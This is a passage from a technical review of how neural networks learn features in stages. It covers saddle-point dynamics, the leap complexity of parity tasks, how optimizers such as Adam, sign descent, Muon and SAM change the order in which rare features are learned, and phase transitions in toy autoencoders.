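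AGF also covers a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer contains attention heads, units that combine information from different positions in the input. The heads in this version have no separate nonlinear step, but their output is a product of three sets of weights, so κ = 3. The input lists example pairs of x and y that follow a linear rule, and the model must predict y for one more x. It learns to use the principal components of x one at a time, from the largest variance to the smallest. AGF's lower bound on the wait for each component is inversely proportional to the square of that component's variance.

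Outside diagonal networks, nobody has proved in general that AGF matches gradient descent as the starting weights approach zero. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues also assumed that a group of neurons activates together, whereas AGF strictly activates one neuron at a time.

### What makes an early solution simple

Researchers often say that networks learn simple functions first, but "simple" can mean many things. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines a function's simplicity by the number of units a network of the given type would need to compute it.

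| Network | A simple solution has few | Weights during a plateau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Modes (low rank) | All neurons combine the same few directions |
| ReLU | Kinks, where the slope of the output changes | Neurons form a few groups with proportional weights |
| Convolutional, which applies small filters across an image | Filters, also called kernels | As in a linear or ReLU network, depending on the type |
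| Linear attention | Heads | A few heads are large and the rest are near zero |

The definition comes from the geometry of the loss. Adding a neuron with all-zero weights to a narrow network at its best solution leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for the new weights is zero, as it is in an all-zero network, so the wider network's full gradient is also zero. If the wider network could do better, this point is typically a saddle. Training a wide network can therefore stall at the best solutions of narrower ones.

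Zhang and colleagues also showed that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one while it trains. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the pair acts as a single neuron. In a typical step, the network moves from a saddle with h effective units to a saddle with h + 1.

A network that starts with many slightly different neurons stays close to these paths only if something grows much faster than everything else. In linear networks, the data causes this difference in growth, because all neurons grow fastest along the data's strongest mode and so end up pointing the same way. If the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂, the weights in other directions have a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first mode reaches full size. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this size is 0.001 if the second mode is half as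 strong as the first. If the second mode is 90 percent as strong, the size is 0.25, which is too large for a clean step.

In networks where a unit's output depends on the square of its input weights, including linear attention, differences in the starting weights are enough to make one unit grow large while many others stay small. The simplest version of the growth equation is dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at v = 0.001 reaches 1 at time 999, when a unit that started at 0.0009, only 10 percent smaller, is still below 0.01. Exponential growth would have kept the ratio between them at 0.9.

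To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues varied the width and the data. Adding neurons to a linear network barely changed its loss curve, but adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values are closer together. When all three modes of the data had equal strength, the linear network learned them in a single step after its initial plateau, but linear attention still learned them in steps. Plateaus alone are therefore not evidence that some features are more frequent or important than others. With unequal modes, the starting weights in an attention network mainly determine which head grows first, and the data determine what that head learns.

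Whether a network learns in steps also depends on its starting weights. Larger random weights shorten the plateaus. At intermediate sizes the network still moves from simpler to more complex solutions, but at very large sizes stepwise learning generally disappears. Small weights are not strictly necessary for steps, because when Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights that used only a few directions, the loss fell at once and then showed plateaus. Small weights do not always lead to steps in networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. These networks begin much like linear ones, but neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so the network does not necessarily approach the saddle with one effective unit.

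### Deeper networks

Zhang and colleagues calculated the course of training for two-layer networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed the first step for deep ReLU networks, in which the weights leave the saddle point at zero. A ReLU network with L layers multiplies L sets of weights, so the formula for the wait applies with κ = L.

They proved that along the fastest escape direction, the later layers are close to rank one, so each passes on roughly a single direction. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4). This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, since ℓ^(1/4) is only 2 at layer 16 and the theorem excludes some of the first layers. The exclusion is necessary because the fastest escape sometimes requires a higher rank in the first layer. For eight points on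 a circle with alternating labels, a three-layer network can escape at a speed of 0.5 by using rank two in its first layer, compared with at most 0.414 when every layer has rank one. Wider networks found the faster direction more often.

A six-layer network trained on MNIST showed the pattern more clearly than the theorem requires. The loss had two plateaus. After the first, one singular value dominated in every layer, especially in layers 4 to 6, and a second became prominent towards the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later steps follow the same pattern, each widening the narrowest point through which information passes. They also saw more distinct plateaus with six layers than with four, and suggest that clean steps in ReLU networks may require depth as well as small weights.

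Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied saddles that deep networks encounter later in training, where some neurons still have weights near zero. They proved that near such a saddle, the small weights stay small for a long time while their direction converges, just as they do at the start of training. In experiments, they observed but did not prove that the network then leaves the saddle and approaches another of the same type. Proving that deep networks learn this way throughout training is still an open problem.

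### Ranking features before training

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, avoid following the weights through time. For each layer, they calculate one matrix from the data and rank the possible features by its eigenvalues. If z is the list of activations entering the layer and y is the label, the matrix is

C = average over examples of y · zzᵀ

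For a direction v, the score vᵀCv is the average of y(v·z)², so it measures how well the squared activation along v predicts the label. The eigenvectors of C are the directions with the largest scores, positive or negative, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. Suppose the labels are +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, with equal numbers of both. If the squared activation along one direction averages 3 for animals and 1 for vehicles, its score is 1. If another averages 50 for both, its score is 0. Principal component analysis would rank the second direction higher because it ignores the labels.

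The link to training holds in a restricted setting where layers train one after another, each starting with much smaller weights than the layer before. To a first approximation, a neuron's weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ then change by a factor of e^(cλt) over time t, where c is a random number that differs between neurons and may be negative. Directions with a large |λ| therefore dominate. The full method keeps the top directions, passes them through a random nonlinear layer, and repeats the calculation for the next layer.

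Dandi and colleagues tested the ranking on CIFAR-10, divided into animals and vehicles. For each direction, they predicted how many images were needed for the signal to stand out from random noise. They compared directions calculated from smaller samples with reference directions calculated from 60,000 images, and the agreement rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. Because this result concerns the amount of data rather than training time, it is closer to what this report calls a phase change than to a training transition.

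The evidence on training time is more limited. When Dandi and colleagues trained the layers one by one, the overlap between the network's features and the predicted ones grew in steps. When they trained all layers together, as is standard, the clean transitions between layers disappeared. Their overlap measure combined eight directions per layer, so it does not show the order in which the network learned individual features. The matrix also does not capture any feature that predicts the label only through higher powers or products of more than two activations.

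### Features that depend on other features

Some features are hard to learn however strong their signal, because the network must learn another feature first. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) studied inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, where the correct output depends on only a few of them. Suppose the output is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄. Knowing any three factors gives no information about the product, so a network that begins to use one gains almost nothing. With random starting weights, the correlation between the gradient and this product is of order d^(−3/2), and learning takes on the order of d³ steps. For d = 100, that is a correlation of about 0.001 and about a million steps.

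Suppose the correct output is instead z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. The network can learn z₁ quickly because z₁ by itself correlates with the output. Once some neurons have a large weight on z₁, adding a small weight on z₂ is enough to fit part of z₁z₂, so the slope for z₂ is no longer tiny. The same then happens for z₃ and z₄. Learning the whole sum requires on the order of d steps, about 100, even though it contains the same four-way product.

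Abbe and colleagues summarize this with a number called the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the sum above and 4 for the product alone. They conjecture that training takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about d steps if the leap is 1.

In one experiment with d = 100 and 300 neurons, the correct output was the sum of four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. These add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs, so learning them is predicted to take on the order of d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The network learned the terms in that order, and the loss plateaued before each drop. Every term equals +1 or −1 with equal probability and has a coefficient of 1, so frequency, importance and target strength are the same for all four and cannot explain the order.

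The proof is narrower than the conjecture. It covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with modified gradient steps, on a particular class of functions with normally distributed inputs. It establishes a sequence of saddles only when the leaps grow as training proceeds. It also assumes that each training step uses a new example. Abbe and colleagues expect that reusing examples would reduce the data needed, but they did not analyse that case.

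Dependency also lets researchers change when a network learns a feature without changing the feature itself. By the formula of Abbe and colleagues, adding the term z₁z₂ to the output z₁z₂z₃z₄ lowers the leap from 4 to 2 and the training time from about d³ steps to about d, while the frequency, importance and target strength of the four-way product stay the same. Testing whether late learning prevents a feature from getting its own direction would also require a network too narrow to give every feature one, but their networks had room for every term.

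## Experiments that vary frequency and the training method

Abbe and colleagues gave every term the same frequency and let dependency determine the order. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks on hundreds of equally difficult tasks and varied only how often each one appeared.

### Five hundred tasks of equal difficulty

The set-up is called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position identifies the subtask. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among these 100, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. As with the products in the previous section, a network cannot learn a subtask one bit at a time.

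Michaud and colleagues chose the positions at random and made the frequency of subtask i proportional to i^(−1.4). The most common subtask then accounts for about 35 percent of the examples, and the rarest for about one example in each batch of 20,000. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and trained for 200,000 steps with Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models. (An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights.)

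The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least common. Since the subtasks are otherwise alike, frequency must be producing this overall order. The average loss still fell smoothly because the drops came at different times. In a variant of the task, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median fall for a single subtask.

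Michaud and colleagues expected the time needed to learn a subtask of frequency p to be proportional to 1/p, but it was closer to p^(−0.81). By this fit, the 100th subtask takes only about 185 times as long to learn as the first, although it is 631 times rarer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a larger discrepancy with two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. Their network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task. Both experiments used Adam, whereas the 1/p prediction comes from plain gradient descent.

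### Why rescaling weakens the effect of frequency

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, this ratio is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount at every step. This simplified version is called sign descent.

A calculation based on Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, shows the effect. Suppose two classes have frequencies 0.99 and 0.01, and each has its own weight, which starts at 1 and should be 0. The loss is

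L = ½ (0.99 w₁² + 0.01 w₂²)

Gradient descent with a step size of 1 multiplies the common class's weight, w₁, by 0.01 and the rare class's weight, w₂, by 0.99 at every step. The common class's error halves within the first step, while the rare class's error takes 35 steps to halve. A larger step size can't speed up the rare class much, because above about 2 the common class's weight overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges.

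Sign descent with a step size of 0.01 lowers both weights by 0.01 per step, because the two gradients have the same sign, even though they differ in size by a factor of 99 at the start. Both errors halve by step 30, and both weights reach zero at step 100. Frequency therefore has no effect on the timing, and neither would importance, since it also multiplies the gradient by a positive number.

The cancellation is complete only if each class has weights of its own. Suppose instead that two tasks share the weights θ₁ and θ₂, both starting at zero. Progress on the common task is s₁ = θ₁ + θ₂, progress on the rare one is s₂ = θ₁ − θ₂, and both should reach 1. With frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and squared error, the sign of each weight's update is the sign of

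θ₁: 0.9(1 − s₁) + 0.1(1 − s₂)

θ₂: 0.9(1 − s₁) − 0.1(1 − s₂)

Both expressions are positive at the start, so the two weights rise together and s₂ stays at zero. That value starts to change only once 0.9(1 − s₁) falls below 0.1, when the common task is 89 percent complete. The rare task finishes at about twice the time one task would need alone. Making the rare task a thousand times rarer hardly changes this, because its delay can't exceed the time the common task takes.

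Liu and colleagues simulated the same situation with 1,000 weights. The rare task's learning time grew roughly as 1/p under gradient descent, but levelled off at twice the common task's under sign descent. Adam fell in between. They also trained on a loss with four parts, scaled by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each part depended on its own weight, but one after another when the problem was rotated so that every part depended on every weight. Gradient descent behaved the same way in both cases.

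Sign descent can therefore produce a strict sequence for a reason unrelated to saddle points. If frequencies fall steeply, tasks finish at roughly equal intervals, and the 100th takes 100 times as long as the first. The fit by Michaud and colleagues implies a ratio of 185, which is between this and the 631 expected from gradient descent. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-task experiment with four settings of Adam's averaging, the average loss fell at a rate that depended on the setting. For the best-performing settings, the rate tended to be between those expected from sign descent and gradient descent.

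In a simplified model of this competition, they found that the unlearned fraction of a task with frequency p is

u = C^p

where C falls from 1 towards 0 as training proceeds. With frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, the rare task still has 77 percent of its progress to make when the common one has 10 percent left. One-layer gradient descent gives the same relation, with C = e^(−t) in suitable units of time. The optimizer changes how quickly C falls, and speeds it up once the common tasks are nearly done, but the common task is ahead throughout.

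### Rare classes in text and images

Kunstner and colleagues studied why Adam outperforms gradient descent by so much more on language than on images. They trained the language model GPT-2 Small and grouped the tokens it was trained to predict by frequency, with each group covering about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version that uses small batches, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

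Rare words might also be harder to predict for other reasons, so a further experiment varied class frequencies in image data. It kept the ten MNIST digit classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a small barcode in the corner. The common and rare classes each made up half of the data. Gradient descent and Adam had both fitted the original digits. On the new data, Adam fitted both halves, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. The same contrast appeared on ImageNet, where the two optimizers performed similarly on a balanced subset but differently on one where the kth most common class had a frequency proportional to 1/k.

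The gap remained when each step used the entire dataset, so it isn't caused by rare classes being absent from most batches. Adding momentum or rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length had less effect than switching to sign descent, which performed much like Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss could improve SGD's performance, which is direct evidence that importance can compensate for low frequency.

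However, unequal class frequencies alone do not make gradient descent fit common classes faster than rare ones. Kunstner and colleagues note that it fits both equally fast if all examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. A class of 5,000 unrelated images is then 5,000 separate things to learn, each as rare as a single image. A class's frequency matters only to the extent that its examples share features.

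Sign descent can also work against rare items when batches are small. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) analyses a model that learns only how often each token occurs, using one adjustable score per token. If a token appears in 1 percent of batches, its score falls by one step in each batch without it and rises by at most one step in each batch with it, so on average it falls by at least 0.98 steps per batch. Part of this fall is common to all scores and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Under SGD, the downward push weakens as the token's predicted probability shrinks, and the occasional batches that contain the token provide large corrections. Sign descent loses both effects because it discards the size of the gradient.

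### Muon

Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, rescales whole directions instead of individual weights. It decomposes a weight matrix's gradient into modes, as in the linear theory, and sets all their strengths to 1. If a matrix stores many facts in perpendicular directions, each fact's frequency determines the strength of its mode in the gradient, so Muon removes most of the difference between common and rare facts. Unlike sign descent, it does this even if the facts are spread over the same weights.

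Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved this for a one-layer model that stores K facts in two frequency groups. In their simulations, 20 percent of the facts made up 80 percent of the data, so each common fact was 16 times as frequent as each rare one. After a single gradient descent step large enough to make the model almost certain of its best-learned fact, the probability it assigns to the worst-learned fact is at most on the order of K^(−15/16), which for large K is little better than guessing. After such a step with Muon, the worst fact is almost as well learned as the best. Sign descent may match Muon or learn some facts much less well than others, depending on how the facts overlap in the weights. Over many steps, the imbalance shrank under all three methods as the rare facts caught up.

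The same paper describes experiments with a 160-million-parameter language model trained on artificial biographies of more than 200,000 people. How often each person appeared in the data followed a power law. With SGD, Adam and Muon, the model quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on the most common people. It did poorly on rare people with SGD and better with Adam, and it learned them fastest and most evenly with Muon. Muon's advantage came mainly from applying it to the feed-forward layers and to the attention weights that carry content between positions. Applying it only to the weights that determine where attention goes had little effect.

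On the barcoded digits, Adam already fits the rare classes, and *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that Muon behaves similarly. Differences between the two optimizers may depend on how a task spreads its features over the weights. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) compared them in a small language model. As the training data became more unequal, a normalized measure of how sharply the loss curves along each update rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon.

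### When weak features come first

The optimizers above shorten the delay for rare features, while sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can reverse the order in which features are learned. SAM searches for solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

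Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied SAM in diagonal linear networks, where each feature has its own chain of weights. Their main analysis uses two layers, a classification loss and a single training example in which feature j has size μⱼ. If both weights for every feature start at the same positive value, each feature's coefficient grows at a percentage rate proportional to

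rⱼ = 2μⱼ (1 − ρμⱼ / n)

Here wⱼ is the current value of each of feature j's two weights, and n is √2 times the Euclidean length of the vector of products μⱼwⱼ. Plain gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, so its rate is 2μⱼ and the largest feature grows fastest. SAM's uphill move reduces each weight in proportion to μⱼ. The gradient for one weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so the move weakens the gradient most for large features and may reverse it. The table gives the rates for four features with ρ = 1.

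| Feature size μ | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 80 | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 5.78 | 6 |
| 4 | −8.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 8 |

The feature whose size is closest to n/(2ρ) grows fastest. As the weights grow, n increases, so the fastest growth shifts from small features to large ones. In one run with five features of sizes 4 to 8, each feature in turn had the largest coefficient, from weakest to strongest.

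The size of the starting weights determines whether this reversal happens. If they are very small, every coefficient shrinks to zero and the network learns nothing. If they are large, the strongest feature leads from the beginning. The reversal occurs only at sizes in between, and it is temporary. Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero and the direction of the coefficients settles, SAM ends up with the same direction as gradient descent does. A one-layer model shows no reversal. A convolutional network trained on MNIST with SAM put more emphasis on faint background pixels than one trained with gradient descent.

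Moon and colleagues distinguish SAM from saddle-to-saddle learning, although SAM's loss curve can resemble it, with an early plateau followed by a rapid drop. The saddle-to-saddle results for diagonal networks concern gradient descent with squared error and small starting weights, where features become active in discrete stages. The order in which SAM learns features comes from its uphill move, which changes the growth rates of all features at once. The smallest starting weights, which produce the clearest stages in gradient descent, make SAM fail altogether.

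This experiment uses a single example that contains all the features, which differ in size. The experiment is therefore evidence that SAM can amplify weak features early, but not that SAM learns rare features before common ones.

### Larger starting weights

Even with plain gradient descent, larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, as the previous section described. They can also change which properties of a feature matter. If the weights u and v of a two-layer linear network start unequal, their product s obeys

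ds/dt = √(δ² + 4s²) · λ(a − s)

where λ is the feature's variance, a is its target strength and δ is the constant u² − v². If δ is zero, the square root equals 2s and growth starts slowly. If |δ| is large compared with s, the square root is almost constant, and the equation becomes that of a one-layer network with a faster clock.

In the earlier two-layer example, features with variance 1 and target strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25 reached their halfway points at times ranging from 6.9 to 24.9. If u starts at 3 and v at 0, all three reach them at time 0.077. The steps disappear, and target strength no longer affects the timing. Frequency still affects it through λ, so a feature ten times rarer would take about ten times as long.

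*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) found the same shift in deep linear networks, from S-shaped curves to exponential ones, as the difference in scale between layers grew. In nonlinear networks, *Get rich quick* (2024) showed that overall scale and the balance between layers both matter, so small starting weights do not guarantee slow, stepwise learning. At the opposite extreme, called the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network's internal features hardly change. But a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a network is in this regime. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights that used exactly as many directions as the task required, and its loss fell exponentially even though it learned a solution with few modes.

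### Which parts of the order carry over

The table compares how long the different methods take to learn a feature that is ten times rarer than another but otherwise the same.

| Method | Setting | Learning time relative to the common feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | Linear networks | About 10 times |
| Adam | 500 parity tasks | About 6.5 times, from the fitted curve |
| Adam | Two parity tasks | About 2 times |
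| Sign descent | Two tasks sharing weights | At most about 2 times |
| Sign descent | Two tasks with separate weights | The same |
| Muon | One-layer model of stored facts | Almost the same |

In every row, common features are learned before rare ones or at the same time, so this part of the prediction does not depend on using plain gradient descent. The size of the delay varies with the training method. Learning time is proportional to 1/p under gradient descent, and a researcher who assumes the same for a model trained with Adam or Muon will expect rare features much too late. The rule that stronger features come first is less reliable than the rule for frequency, because large starting weights can remove the effect of target strength and SAM can temporarily favour small features over large ones.

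Networks still learn in separate steps under some changes of training method, though the cause can differ. In gradient descent with small starting weights, the steps come from saddle points, while in sign descent they come from competition over shared weights. Steps also appear in large models trained with Adam. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*) found that the loss on individual tokens during pretraining tends to fall in short drops at widely different times.

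## Sudden changes while a toy autoencoder trains

Unlike most of the networks in the last two sections, the toy autoencoder does not have room for everything it has to learn, so its features compete for space. Researchers can follow each feature's direction from one training step to the next.

### Jumps in dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues followed a model with many features of equal frequency and importance. By the end of training, each feature shared a dimension with one other feature that pointed the opposite way. This arrangement is called an antipodal pair, and it gives both features a dimensionality of 1/2. On the way to that value, some features jumped abruptly from one dimensionality to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the result independently.

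The features in this model were interchangeable, so differences in frequency or importance cannot explain which of them jumped first. The remaining explanation is chance in the starting weights and the training examples.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. Similarly, in the linear theory, thousands of S-shaped curves add up to a smooth one. But the jumps in the toy autoencoder may have a different cause. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. For some combinations of frequency and importance, the loss has two minima, and McGrath suggested that the jumps could be moves from one to the other. Unlike a saddle point, a local minimum has no downhill way out, so leaving it takes noise or a large step, but in both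 cases the loss curve shows a plateau followed by a drop.

There is some evidence that training does get stuck. When Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, gradient descent did not move easily between arrangements and often finished in one that was not the best. They had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

### Groups before individual features

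A second experiment used three dimensions and six features, divided into two sets of three. The features in a set were always present or absent together, but their values when present were unrelated. The loss fell in distinct stages, each matching a simple change in the shape formed by the six columns. The model first found a linear solution like that of principal component analysis and later moved to a better one that relies on the ReLU.

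The variances in the data may explain why the linear solution comes first. If each set is present with a small probability p, the pattern in which its three members rise and fall together has a variance of about 5p/6, while any pattern that distinguishes the members has a variance of only p/12. In a linear autoencoder, short columns grow at a rate proportional to variance, so the shared pattern grows ten times as fast. While the model has learned only the shared patterns, the three columns of a set point in the same direction and each feature has a dimensionality of 1/3.

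In the final arrangement, the six columns point to the corners of an octahedron. They lie along three perpendicular axes, each with a feature from one set at one end and a feature from the other set at the opposite end. Features in the same set are therefore perpendicular and do not interfere. Features at opposite ends of an axis cause errors only when both sets are present at once. Each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2. Runs commonly ended in an octahedron, but the arrangements midway through training varied between runs.

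In this run, features overlapped heavily at first and separated later. Elhage and colleagues still left open whether superposition appears early or late in training. They were also much more confident that superposition itself would carry over to real networks than that their results on learning over time would.

### From five corners to six

In their 2023 paper on dynamical and Bayesian transitions, Chen and colleagues studied a toy autoencoder with six features and two dimensions. It is small enough that they could calculate many of the points where training can stall. Each input contains exactly one feature, whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All six features are equally likely and equally important.

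With two dimensions, each column of W is an arrow in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero when the tips of some of the arrows form a regular polygon centered on the origin. The model drops the remaining features. In the standard case, a dropped feature has an arrow of length zero and a negative bias that keeps its output at zero.

| Corners | Features dropped | Dimensionality of each stored feature | Loss | Complexity λ |
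| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.11111 | About 5.3 (estimated) |
| 5 | 1 | 2/5 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

When the arrangement goes from five corners to six, a feature that had been dropped gets a corner. Its contribution to the loss falls by 86 percent, from 1/18 (0.0556) to 0.0080. Each of the other five features now contributes 0.0080 as well, triple the 0.0026 it contributed before.

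The drawback of a sixth corner is that neighbouring arrows are closer together, 60 degrees apart instead of 72, so more of each feature leaks into its neighbours. The best six-cornered solution suppresses this leakage with a more negative bias, −0.62 instead of −0.28, and makes the arrows longer to compensate. When a feature is present with value x, its output is ReLU(1.37x − 0.28) with five corners and ReLU(1.74x − 0.62) with six. The five-cornered model therefore outputs zero for any stored feature weaker than about 0.21, and the six-cornered model for any feature weaker than about 0.35.

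### The local learning coefficient

The last column of the table gives the local learning coefficient, written λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Around each solution is a region of weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 128 when λ = 7 and about 362 when λ = 8.5. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss.

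For the solutions with five and six corners, λ is half the number of independent ways of changing the weights that raise the loss. The model has 18 adjustable numbers, 12 in W and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so with six corners there are 17 ways to raise it and λ is 8.5. With five corners, the bias of the dropped feature can be any sufficiently negative number, and its arrow can point anywhere as long as it stays short. The bias and the arrow's two coordinates can therefore vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 ways to raise it and a λ of 7. This count fails with four corners because the loss is not smooth enough there, so the value in the table is an estimate from sampling.

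### How many examples favour six corners

Singular learning theory, the theory behind λ, mainly describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights, called the prior, and updates it using n training examples to get the posterior. Unlike gradient descent, this process has no training steps, so the posterior changes only when examples are added.

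Around each solution is a region of similar weight settings. The posterior probability of the region depends on how well the solution fits the data, which contributes a factor of e^(−nL), where L is its loss. It also depends on how many settings fit almost equally well. Only those within about 1/n of the best loss count for much, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

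F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

Here log is the natural logarithm and c is the sum of the terms that hardly depend on n. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. With few examples, a region with a higher loss can be more probable if its λ is low. As n grows, nL grows faster than log n, so the region with the lower loss becomes more probable.

Six corners lower the loss by 0.02055 and raise λ by 1.5. Ignoring c, the two solutions are equally probable when

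0.02055 n = 1.5 log n

which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also included the effect of their prior, a bell curve centred on zero that favours small weights. The six-cornered solution has longer arrows and larger biases, so its constant is 6.378, compared with 3.624 for five corners. Adding the difference of 2.754 to the right-hand side moves the crossing point to n ≈ 601. By this formula, five corners are about 34 times as probable as six at 400 examples, and six corners are about 1,700 times as probable as five at 1,000.

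The paper's probability model uses half the squared error, but the loss values in its formula omit the factor of one half. Including it would move the calculated crossing point from 601 to about 1,300 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, six corners overtook five between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees with 601, so the sampling probably used the full squared error too.

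### What carries over to gradient descent

Chen and colleagues then trained the same model with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started each run close to a four-cornered solution to make transitions easier to observe, but only a minority of the 30 runs moved from one plateau to another. Because of this starting point, the runs do not show whether training from small random weights would pass through four corners.

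The loss plateaued at the values of the solutions that Chen and colleagues had classified, and at each transition it fell while the estimated λ rose. Some runs went from a four-corner solution to a five-corner one, but none went from five corners to six, although the posterior strongly favours six at 1,000 examples.

The formula for the loss suggests a reason. Close to the standard five-cornered solution, the loss does not depend on the dropped feature's weights. The feature's output is zero for every input, and small changes to its arrow or bias leave it at zero, so the loss has no slope that would make the feature grow. In some runs, the dropped feature's bias became slightly positive. The model then output the feature's average value of 1/12 for every input, which lowered the loss to 0.06180, but the feature still had no arrow. Chen and colleagues allow that the step from five corners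 to six may happen in training with low probability.

This failure shows that a network can miss a late feature because it has already stored others. Here it stored only five of the six features, although all six have the same frequency, importance and target strength, and the lowest-loss solution in the table stores them all. The experiment is too artificial to show how often this happens, since it began from an arrangement that already excluded two features.

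Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, a number of examples at which the posterior switches between the same two solutions. They do not propose the reverse, and the posterior's switch from five corners to six has no counterpart in training. Their calculations support a counterpart for most of the training transitions they saw, but are inconclusive for two. For a move from four corners to five, the counterpart is at about 380 examples. The evidence also depends on imprecise estimates of λ during training. For some of the simplest solutions, the estimates were negative, which the true value cannot be.

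Even if the hypothesis is right, the Bayesian account does not predict learning times. It identifies solutions where training may pause and predicts that complexity will rise as the loss falls, but it can't predict how long each pause lasts, because n in the free-energy formula is the number of examples, which stayed at 1,000 throughout each run.

Later work has only partly reconciled the two kinds of learning. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior, although the theory has been a useful guide in experiments. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory matched networks trained with Adam, but only after the researchers discarded runs that got stuck in poor local minima. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that late in training, SGD behaves like a modified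 posterior restricted to the solutions it can reach. That would fit the polygon runs, in which training did not reach the more probable six-cornered solution.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise after the loss has reached zero. The analysis suggests that the weights then drift towards solutions with a lower λ, so complexity would rise only when that lowers the loss. Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to the predicted one. The theory also requires a loss that is smooth in a strict sense, which excludes networks with ReLU.

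The pattern of falling loss and rising λ also occurs outside autoencoders. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports it for a network that learns the shortest path across a grid. Performance improved in steps, and the estimated λ rose quickly at each one.

### Rare features that only look shared

Features that are still separating can be mistaken for features that will share a direction permanently. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, met this problem while reproducing Elhage and colleagues' experiments. One set of models had 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own direction and sharing had no benefit. Bal classed a feature as dedicated if its dimensionality was above 0.9 and as shared if between 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives averages over three runs.

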